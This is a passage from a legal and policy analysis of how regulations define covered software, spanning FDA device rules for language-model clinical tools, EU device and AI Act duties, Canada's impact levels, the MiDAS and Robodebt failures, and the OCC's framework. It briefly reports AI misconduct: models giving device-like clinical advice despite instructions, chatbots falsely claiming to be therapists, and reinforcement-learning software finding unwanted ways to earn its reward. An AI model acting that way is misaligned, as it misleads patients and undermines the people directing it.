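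The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate clinical service, but doesn't mention a language model. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin product, d-Nav, and found that they had the same intended use. It also approved a plan for future changes, on the condition that they preserve UpDoc's "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and don't alter its core clinical decisions.

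The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that, according to a government spokesperson, the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. This seems to contradict UpDoc's announcement. The definition the FDA used in 2024 may explain the discrepancy, because it requires generative AI to be "integral to the device's output or functionality". If deterministic code computes the dose and a language model only talks to the patient, the agency may not count the product as a generative AI device. UpDoc is a regulated device either way, so the disagreement affects only how the FDA labels it.

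The regulatory answers for the clinic program would be the same with either technology. The program rates urgency from symptoms, and the FDA's stroke triage examples suggest that this is a medical purpose. It uses a letter rather than a scan, so it probably meets the first two criteria. The basic version fails criterion 3 because code books the slot and no health professional receives a recommendation. If a nurse reviewed every rating alongside the relevant passages of the letter, the maker could argue that the FDA should exercise enforcement discretion, as it does for single risk scores. Review by a receptionist wouldn't help, since the FDA counts only people with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care as health professionals.

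The step that passes emergency symptoms to a nurse is harder to exempt. The FDA treats an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis as a device function because the decision is time-critical. Replacing the language model with a table that assigns points to each symptom wouldn't change any of this, although it could make criterion 4 easier to meet.

### Products that mix device and non-device functions

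The FDA classifies each function separately. Under section 520(o)(2), it can't regulate an excluded function as a device just because the same product has a device function. But when the FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function, it may consider how the other functions affect that function. The agency describes this method in separate guidance on products with multiple functions.

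A function in this sense is a distinct purpose of the product, not a particular piece of code. Booking appointments and rating urgency are two purposes, so the clinic program has a non-device function and a device function. The FDA could ask whether a booking error might leave an urgent patient waiting, but it wouldn't otherwise review the booking function.

Extracting symptoms from the letter is different, because the program does it to rate urgency. The extraction step, the language model's judgment and the rules that act on that judgment all serve this medical purpose, so the maker would struggle to exclude the extraction step from the device by calling it a separate data tool. If the maker sold the same extraction code to the clinic's billing department for a non-medical purpose, the code wouldn't be a device there.

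### The European test has no exemption for reviewable advice

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose. Its definition names software and covers products that the manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. Guidance from the EU's device authorities (MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025) adds two conditions. The software must do more than store, transmit or simply search data, and it must do so for the benefit of individual patients. Software that counts a hospital's admissions for its annual budget therefore doesn't qualify, but the clinic program's urgency rating does.

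EU law has no equivalent of section 520(o)(1)(E). In *Snitem* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a software function that checks a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device, even though a doctor makes the final decision. The FDA lists notifications about drug interactions as non-device functions if the clinician can review their basis. A program that looks up two medicines in a table and warns the doctor can therefore be a device in France but not in the United States.

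MDCG 2019-11 lets the manufacturer divide mixed software products into modules. Only modules with a medical purpose must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, so a billing module need not. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules based on their intended use. If it intends the modules to work together, it must ensure that the whole combination is safe. The American approach also sets the boundary by medical purpose and holds the manufacturer responsible for interactions across it.

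The choice of technology does matter for the AI Act. The clinic program is both a medical device and an AI system if it uses a language model, but only a device if it uses a hand-written table of points. From August 2028, AI devices that need assessment by an outside body will also face the AI Act's high-risk duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's product list. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, and the EU would introduce comparable requirements through device law. This would reduce overlapping duties, and purpose would remain just as important to the definition of a device.

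### When the maker claims no medical purpose

A general-purpose chatbot can discuss a patient's symptoms as readily as the clinic program, but its maker usually doesn't sell it for that purpose. In its 2024 paper, the FDA wrote that current foundation models, its term for generative models with a wide range of capabilities, are not generally intended for use as devices. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's remit, according to MedTech Dive.

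Suppliers state that people should not use their language models for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly relies on them for that purpose, according to the review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

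In the United States, a product may count as a medical device even if its maker disclaims medical use. FDA regulations define intended use by the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as from its advertising. The European definition depends more on the manufacturer's own words, since intended purpose means the use described in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A maker that avoids medical claims may therefore have a stronger defence in Europe, even though Europe defines devices more broadly.

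*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether language models give only non-device decision support. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 for decision support in a range of clinical scenarios and instructed them to comply with the FDA's guidance. The models readily gave device-like advice despite the instructions. A later version of the paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

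The experiment doesn't show that either product was legally a device, because that depends on what the maker intends the software to do, not on a single answer. The researchers were also trying to induce such answers, and they tested only two language models. Both are now old, and newer ones may follow the instructions better. The finding matters most for a company that sells a clinical reference tool and claims that it only lists options, because an instruction to the language model may not keep that claim true. Orchestration code could reject any answer with fewer than three options, but it would have more trouble detecting an answer that lists three and presents two as obviously wrong.

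Agents widen the problem because each new tool can add a use that the maker never described. Freyer and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that device rules built around a narrow, fixed purpose don't suit agents that can carry out many clinical tasks. They suggested that regulators could eventually assess agents somewhat as medicine trains and qualifies clinicians, giving more autonomy to those that have shown they can handle it. The FDA cited their paper in August 2026 when it proposed testing products for general competence, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

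That proposal is part of the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency suggests judging the risk of a generative AI device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", but leaves open which generative functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold question of critical importance to many developers.

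The FDA wrote that some agents may be devices and others not, depending on what they do. Agents that only write up notes or contact patients might not be devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency asked about autonomous action over several steps and the use of external tools. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments.

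In the paper, the FDA proposes to judge how strongly an output directs the user by looking at its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction any less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. It proposes this only for rating the risk of products that are already devices. If it also used this approach to decide which products count as devices, makers would find it harder to rely on a disclaimer that their chatbot's ordinary behaviour contradicts.

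### How well purpose works as a test

Like most laws on automated decisions, a purpose test covers hand-written errors, such as an insulin formula that confuses two units of measurement, as well as learned ones. A maker also can't change its software's intended purpose by changing how the software calculates.

The maker can apply the intended-purpose test before selling anything, whereas under New York City's hiring law, whether a tool is covered depends on each employer. A stated purpose also gives regulators a standard to measure the product against. They can check whether an insulin program calculates the right dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, but they have no comparable way to check whether a general chatbot works.

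These advantages shrink as the purpose becomes more open-ended. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that the bounds of a device's intended use can be hard to confirm because generative AI can take on diverse new tasks. Without clear bounds, the agency can't easily decide how risky the device is or which requirements apply. In a regulatory analysis, *What does the advent of generative AI mean*, DiAngelo (2024) suggested that the FDA's existing frameworks might be at "their breaking point".

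Makers also benefit from claiming less under this test. A company that openly sells a diagnostic assistant has to pay for studies and go through FDA review, while a more capable chatbot can answer the same questions without its supplier doing either. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative tools and similar products while they wait for clearer rules.

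Patient advocates and businesses want different remedies. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, insists in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition.

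The business federation is right about the limits of the statute, and there is a practical reason for them too. If the ability to answer medical questions made a product a medical device, the definition would cover search engines and perhaps electronic textbooks, and the FDA would have to review products whose makers never had medicine in mind. But the current definition already allows the agency to do more than it does. A chatbot that invites users to upload their blood tests and then recommends changes to their medicines has a medical purpose by design, regardless of its terms of service, so the FDA could act against it without a new law.

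The harder case is a chatbot with no health features whose user types in a list of symptoms. Its maker may know from its own data that thousands of people do this every day, yet it built nothing for that use. A test based on the maker's purpose gives little basis for treating the chatbot as a medical device, even if its answer persuades someone with chest pain to stay at home.

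## The case for classifying by consequence rather than by technique

A regulator who classified software by its consequences would first ask how much harm a chatbot's wrong answer could do to someone who stays at home because of it. That potential harm would decide whether the law applied, regardless of the chatbot's method or its maker's stated purpose.

Laws on automated decisions classify software by how much it contributes to a decision, whereas a consequence test classifies it by how much the decision matters. A program that assigns office parking spaces without human involvement makes the whole decision, but the decision matters little. Legislators usually exclude such cases by listing the decisions they want to cover, such as hiring and lending. Those lists are a rough test of consequence, and supporters of classifying by consequence want legal definitions to depend on it more.

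### Canada grades systems by their effect on people

Canada's federal government has taken this approach since 2019, when the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive binds federal departments, not private companies. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" and lists rules-based systems alongside regression and neural networks as possible techniques. The directive would cover the 40% calculator if a department used it to decide on student loans.

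Almost anything that helps officials decide about a member of the public meets this definition, so departments mainly distinguish between systems at a later step. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effect | How long it lasts | Who may make the final decision |
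|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high | Permanent | A person |

A system's level depends on its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. The department must have experts review any system at Level II or above. A neural network that sorts incoming post could stay at Level I, with few duties, while a hand-written rule that cuts off someone's disability benefit could reach Level III.

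As well as consequences, the questionnaire covers whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain, so a language model can score higher than a hand-written rule that does the same job. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15%.

### Two ways to write the definition

Schuett argues that laws shouldn't use the term "artificial intelligence" to set their scope. He surveys existing definitions of AI, finds that they don't meet the most important requirements for a legal definition, and recommends that legislators instead name the sources of the risks they want to reduce. These include applications such as facial recognition and capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

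Schuett thinks a technique belongs in a law's scope if the technique itself causes the risk. One example is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The software may find an unwanted way to earn it, and a law aimed at that problem has good reason to mention reinforcement learning. Schuett therefore supports the consequence test less fully than his risk-based language suggests.

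In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022), the legal scholar Rashida Richardson offers legislators a long and a short definition, both for software that governments use and neither based on technique. The short one covers systems that use computation to "aid or replace" government decisions, judgments or policy implementation, provided that they affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. This condition narrows the definition, as the word "infers" does in the AI Act. A spreadsheet formula qualifies if it determines who gets housing, and a sophisticated forecast of road repairs might not.

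Richardson's test is still yes-or-no, unlike the Canadian levels. It leaves legislators to decide whether a system that slightly delays a parking permit should be subject to the same duties as one that sends people to prison.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The strongest evidence for ignoring technique comes from two government systems that harmed large numbers of people using rules that people had written.

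Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. Employers often reported earnings by the quarter, so MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning for the whole quarter.

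When the figures conflicted, MiDAS sent the person a short set of multiple-choice questions, often to an online account they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In all, the agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure the benefit of human review, because the agency hadn't assigned cases to the groups at random.

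The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for having their property seized without due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a similar shortcut. People on social security reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The government's software divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

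Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software counts A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculates a debt. The student then has to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

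The arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed steady earnings for many people who needed benefits because their earnings had stopped. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000. The government repaid that money and added A$112 million in a settlement. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

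### Which definitions would have covered them

None of the laws and guidance described so far applied to either system. The table shows how their definitions would classify each system by technique and role alone, if they covered public benefits in Michigan and Australia.

| Definition | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance of 2011, UK SS1/23 | Arguably, because it relied on an assumption about earnings | Arguably, for the same reason |
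| US banking guidance of 2026 | No | No |
| Canada's banking guideline E-23 | Probably | Probably |
| EU AI Act | No, people wrote the rules | No, people wrote the rules |
| GDPR Article 22, California privacy rules | Yes, where nobody properly reviewed the finding | Yes, where nobody properly reviewed the debt |
| New York City's hiring law | No, no listed technique | No, no listed technique |
| Colorado's law, California's civil rights regulations | Yes | Yes |
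| Medical device law | No medical purpose | No medical purpose |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes |

The two American banking definitions classify an averaged fortnightly income differently because of one phrase. The 2011 definition included methods that apply "assumptions" to produce estimates, and the average is an estimate that depends on an assumption. An obvious validation test would have been to compare the average with the actual fortnightly earnings of a few hundred people whose payslips were available. Under the 2026 text, the same calculation is simple arithmetic with no listed theory behind it, so nobody would validate it as a model.

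Canada's directive would have had the most effect. A demand for several times the original benefit, followed by deductions from wages, looks like at least a Level III decision, so a person would have had to make the final finding of fraud.

The two cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so we can't infer from them whether hand-written rules cause more harm than learned ones, or how often either does. They also don't show that a wider definition would have prevented the harm. Robodebt was unlawful under the existing social security legislation, and the royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit it. Officials who disregarded that legislation might also have disregarded a law with a wider definition.

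A law's scope definition can still subject a system to duties that expose such a problem sooner. The commission recommended that the government let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated services. That duty would have helped with Robodebt, since anyone who read the averaging rule could have seen the flaw, but a law limited to software that learns or infers would not have imposed it.

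### The OCC adopts the reasoning for bank examiners

The OCC, an American bank supervisor, made a version of this argument in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which it issued on 4 November. The bulletin provides a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

The OCC writes that a bank may classify risk by "potential consequences, transfer of agency, and the degree of human oversight" rather than by the system's technical sophistication. Transfer of agency means, roughly, how much power to act the bank gives the software. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

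By these criteria, the basic loan program is a high-risk use. A wrong answer can keep someone from getting a loan, the program acts on its own answer, and a person normally sees only the files the code can't process. Replacing the language model with a hand-written table of overtime patterns would change none of that. Requiring a loan officer's approval could lower the rating, and letting the program transfer the loan money itself would raise it.

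Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, how explainable the output is and which other systems depend on it. As in Canada, technique can affect the rating through explainability, but it isn't the main test.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, with a definition of each tier, and a lexicon of technical terms. The OCC presents both as supplements to the framework's sixteen components, such as testing, privacy and vendor risk. A bank doesn't have to adopt the tiers, and placing a use in one doesn't automatically create a duty. The Canadian levels, by contrast, determine whether a person must make the decision.

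### How far this fills the gap left in April

The April guidance gave examiners nothing to use for generative and agentic AI. The OCC connects the two documents in a footnote that describes the new framework as "more applicable" to such systems. An examiner visiting a bank that has the loan program now has a structured list of things to check.

The framework also corrects two weaknesses in the April approach. It separates important uses of a language model from trivial ones, and it lets a bank count the effect on customers, including refused applicants, as well as its own losses.

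But the framework puts little pressure on a bank that does nothing. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess their own systems with the document. Like the April guidance, it contains no enforceable standards. Even when the OCC addresses guidance to banks, the OCC rule reproduced by CustomsMobile allows examiners to cite it as an example of sound practice but not to enforce it.

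The framework also comes only from the OCC, one of the three agencies behind the April guidance. OCC examiners supervise national banks and federal savings associations. A state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC could run the same loan program without its examiner having such a framework.

So the gap has narrowed mainly for examiners at OCC banks. The framework may be most useful as a draft. The OCC plans to update it regularly, and the three agencies could borrow its criteria if they ever write generative AI guidance for banks.

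### Why a bank supervisor calls AI "Super Intelligence"

In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. But the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that federal agencies used to call artificial intelligence.

The change comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that federal agencies must use the new name in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that organisations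 now have a terminology problem even though their legal obligations have not changed. A national bank's compliance staff may have to record the same program as SI for the OCC and as an AI system for European regulators.

The order also leaves in force the federal definition of AI in title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401(3). The first sentence of that definition describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. On its own, this could cover the 40% calculator, MiDAS and Robodebt. The next sentence is narrower because it describes AI systems as using inputs to perceive environments, to "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and to use "model inference" to formulate options. A rule written by a programmer does not perform that abstraction.

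The OCC defines SI by reference to section 9401(3), so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may not count as SI. The framework might therefore not cover the example the OCC used to show why technique shouldn't matter. The OCC adds that SI also includes the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI technologies, but this doesn't help an examiner classify a payment rule. An examiner can still review the rule as an ordinary operational risk, so the gap matters more as a drafting lesson. A supervisor can rank systems by consequence and still leave out the dangerous ones if a technical definition determines which systems get ranked.

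A new definition may be coming. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, which put the deadline at 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 5 December, though the adviser may have submitted one privately. Either way, Wiley expects the scope of federal law to stay the same until Congress amends the statutes.

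### The case for keeping a limit on technique

The objection about spreadsheets is hardest to answer for a test with no technical limit. If a law classified systems by consequence alone, it could cover a hospital's staff rota, a school's timetable and a charity's formula for dividing grants, since a mistake in any of them could hurt someone. Canada avoids some of this by covering only administrative decisions in federal departments. A law for private companies would have no such natural boundary, so it would need to list the decisions it covers or set a minimum level of harm.

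Grading reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to find and rate every qualifying tool before deciding that it needs no further attention. A large bank could assign a team to this. A lender with twelve employees and several hundred spreadsheets would find it much harder, and would spend most of that effort on tools that have worked for years.

Firms also need to know whether a rule covers their program before they build it, but the program's consequences depend on who uses it and for what. Schuett himself requires a legal definition to be practicable, so that lawyers can apply it to a concrete case without great effort. A company that sells a tool for summarising documents can't easily say what happens if a summary is wrong, because one customer will use it for meeting notes and another for asylum files.

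This objection is weaker when the software makes one known decision. State law in Michigan set the penalty for fraud, so it was clear before the first wrongful accusation that a finding of fraud could cost a person several times the original benefit. Product liability courts can wait for harm and then ask who caused it, but regulators can apply a scope test based on consequences beforehand, because they only have to estimate how bad a mistake would be. They don't have to estimate how often mistakes will happen, which nobody knew about MiDAS in 2013.

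A bigger difficulty is that Canadian departments rate their own systems and have a reason to choose the lower level in borderline cases. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, most of them federal, when departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools are older than the directive or don't make decisions about people, so the figures don't measure how many departments broke the rules. But they make it hard to believe that self-rating gives the public a full picture.

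Broad categories can also hide important differences. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators and investors treated all AAA-rated investments as similarly safe, even though corporate bonds and slices of pooled mortgage debt carried quite different risks of default. A "high consequence" tier could mislead in the same way by grouping the 40% rule with the language model's judgment about overtime.

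The 40% rule and the language model fail in different ways. A reviewer can read the rule, see whom it excludes and know that it will treat the next thousand applicants the same way. But the reviewer can't tell by reading the model whether it calls a nurse's overtime "stable" more often than a taxi driver's. The bank has to run the model on many files and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes it. This is a good reason for a law to require different checks for learned software, but a much weaker reason to leave the 40% rule unchecked. Robodebt also used a fixed formula, and it raised unfounded debts against 433,000 people.

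## Whether the law attaches to the model or to the system built around it

If a language model needs different checks from the fixed rule that uses its output, legislators also have to decide who should carry them out. The company that trained the model knows most about how it was made, while the lender that built the loan program knows what the program is for. The EU AI Act places duties on both, and legal scholars disagree about which should bear more responsibility.

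### Two layers in one Act

The loan program as a whole is an AI system because its language model infers. The Act has a separate category for the language model itself. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its FAQ, says models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further components, such as a user interface.

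The Commission expects a typical agent to contain a general-purpose model and, because it will have some form of interface, to be an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems therefore both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

The boundary between model and system is unclear because the Act never defines "AI model" in general. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most official definitions derive from the OECD's, and the OECD's 2024 text describes a model variously as a component of a system, a representation of something, and any function that turns inputs into outputs.

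Sun and colleagues propose a simpler distinction for neural networks. The model is its architecture and trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the system is the model plus everything else. Under that definition, the lender's instructions, tools and 40% rule are all part of the system.

### Measuring a model by its training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify general-purpose models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

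For many language models, a developer can estimate the figure by multiplying three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

One of the Commission's example models has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts it over the threshold. Another model is about six times larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but it falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

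The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", and the Act's definition takes precedence over it. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is surprisingly versatile. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models it had used as examples were non-commercial research models that the Act shouldn't cover.

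Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the lender's rented language model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Further training of the whole model leaves the parameter count unchanged, so by the same formula the lender would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Training on 100 million tokens of old loan files would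 use one fifty-thousandth of that amount. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

These figures appear to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the threshold at the end of July. The pressure to revise seems to concern the higher figure. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass a threshold dating from 2023, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

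### A better harness uses no training compute

The lender can also change what its program does without training anything. It might give the language model tools to search or to transfer the loan money, store earlier cases in a memory that the code consults, or ask the same question ten times and keep the most common answer. None of this changes the model's parameters. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the lender's share stays at zero however much compute it uses to run the model.

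Swapping the harness usually changes test scores modestly, but Liu and Han measured one 14-point gap between harnesses running the same language model. A firm that gained that much by rewriting its harness still wouldn't become a model provider.

Compute is only an indicator. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Adding tools, however powerful, does not meet that test, because it changes only what surrounds the model. Legislators would have to rewrite the modification rule for it to cover harnesses.

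Tools do matter elsewhere in the model rules. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. But the extra duties then fall on the model's provider, not on whoever wrote the harness.

The harness builder's duties come from the system layer and depend on what the system is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with almost the same architecture. One that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. For a coding agent that can run tests and deploy software, the paper lists transparency duties under the AI Act and notes that the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products may also apply. A company can therefore build a very capable harness for a use outside the high-risk list and have few duties under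 either the model or the system layer of the Act.

The transparency duties, at least, have become more specific about agents. Mayer Brown reports that under guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

### Who is the provider of the loan program

Suppose the lender rents its language model from one company and buys an agent framework (ready-made orchestration code) from another. The lender adds its own instructions and the 40% rule, and uses the resulting system for consumer loans under its own name.

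The company that trained the language model is the provider of the general-purpose model. The lender is normally the provider of the AI system, because it assembled the parts and put the program into service. It is also the system's deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority.

The framework vendor's duties depend on what it sold. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

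| What the vendor sold | Likely provider of the high-risk system | What the vendor owes the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code without a language model | Lender | A written agreement on information and assistance, unless the code is free and open-source |
| A general agent, with credit uses clearly excluded | Lender, once it uses the agent for credit | No duty to cooperate as the original provider, though a written agreement may still be necessary |
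| A general agent, with no uses excluded | Vendor, under the Commission's draft guidelines | A provider's ordinary duties, such as instructions for use |
| An agent for assessing borrowers | Vendor, unless the lender rebrands or substantially modifies it | The same, plus documentation and technical access if the lender takes over as provider |

The second and third rows differ by one sentence in the vendor's terms. According to Mayer Brown, the draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable without ruling them out. The vendor therefore has good reason to state that its agent is not for credit, recruitment or medicine. That statement also relieves the vendor of the duty in Article 25(2) to give a new provider technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing.

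A lender that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and has less help than it otherwise would. Article 25(4) may still help it, because it requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. But a vendor that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms to restrict high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest duties they can foresee. If more vendors add technical restrictions to their contractual ones, fewer lenders will become providers by accident.

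The answer in the last row depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Adding a tool that pays out loans without anyone's approval probably counts, but lowering the limit from 40% to 35% probably doesn't if the vendor built the limit as an adjustable setting.

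The lender can become the provider of the language model even without training it. This happens if the lender obtained the model outside the EU, from a supplier that had clearly ruled out its use in the EU, and then built it into a system for the EU market.

Real supply chains may include a cloud host, a data vendor and a consultant who wrote the instructions. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes them as often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act. The more firms contribute to an agent, the more its provider depends on written agreements to find out how the parts behave.

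### Where legal analyses put the weight

Scholars broadly agree that the Act covers agents without treating them as a separate category. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that an agent's legal treatment depends on its purpose, its field of use, its risk class and the roles of the firms involved, not on whether its architecture is agentic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may itself be a general-purpose AI system (one that serves many purposes), and that a customer can later turn it into a high-risk system.

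They differ over who is best placed to reduce the risk. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, treats agents as general-purpose models with added scaffolding. Its researcher Staes-Polet argues in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that responsibilities are shared across the whole supply chain, but that model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the expertise and resources.

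Nannini and colleagues start from the finished agent and want its provider to list every external action the agent can take, every data flow and connected system, and everyone the agent affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", because they expect interactions between agents to create new risks there.

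Much of this is a difference of emphasis, but it would matter for the coding agent. If regulators relied on the model's provider, the provider would have to foresee what other firms' harnesses might let its model do. If they focused on orchestration, the firm that connected the agent to live servers would have its own duties, even though coding isn't on the high-risk list.

### Few suppliers, many users

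The practical argument for placing duties on model providers is that most agents run on models from a few suppliers. Nannini and colleagues name seven model families and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A regulator can supervise a few suppliers far more closely than thousands of lenders, employers and clinics. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a supplier corrects a fault, every customer that moves to the corrected version benefits.

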